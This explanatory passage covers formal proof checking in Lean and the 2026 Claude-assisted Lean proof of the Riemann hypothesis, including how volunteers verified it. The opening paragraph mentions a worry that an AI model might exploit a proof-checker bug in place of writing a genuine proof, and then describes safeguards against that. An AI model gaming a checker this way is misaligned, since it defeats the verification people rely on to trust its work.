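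The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner reports that people had found very few serious ones until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them and several turned up within a short time. Some users worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner hasn't seen a model do this unless someone asked it to.

One safeguard is to check the same proof with several independently written programs, which are unlikely to share a bug. A stronger one is a checker that has itself been proved never to accept a false theorem, such as Breitner's con-leche (2026). That guarantee assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, as most of mathematics does. Hales notes that set theory can be translated into the kind of logic Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into a slightly stronger set theory, so the two foundations are related.

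### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code.

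*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's account that Claude found the proof over months of repeated work guided by Alpöge, not from a single prompt. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a new related result about the zeta function, which other staff then helped to formalize. The final proof therefore reflects expert direction and a great deal of computation as well as the model's own reasoning.

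The code runs to about 17 million lines, and versions in ordinary language exceeded 250,000 pages, too long for any journal to referee. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, was far shorter, yet Kung and colleagues recall that its referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales, who had found the proof, then led a project to formalize it, which took about 20 work-years.

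The check took about a day for the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers answered four questions that Buzzard had published the week before.

| Question | How the volunteers checked |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | They used Mathlib's statement, which experts had already reviewed |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
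| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a copy that depends only on Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it |

The first answer is unusually strong. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year earlier. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. The checkers also worked on an exported record that contains only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. The communities declared full confidence in the result.

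Their certificate covers the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, Alpöge's release concerns the generalized hypothesis, the same claim about a wider family of functions.

### Correct but not yet understood

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the ideas in one proof often help with others. Lean's check of a proof doesn't provide that explanation. Two days after the release, KIberblick reported that nobody yet understood the proof.

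Readers of the formal code can pick any lemma, see exactly what it assumes and rely on it without checking the millions of lines beneath it. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus told Tsoukalas and colleagues that even its unfinished proofs improved their understanding of a problem, because they could concentrate on the gaps. But those proofs were short enough to read, and in 17 million lines of code, the hard part is finding the lemmas that contain the new ideas.

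On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson expected Alpöge's proof to stand because Lean had checked it, but thought extracting its ideas would take years.
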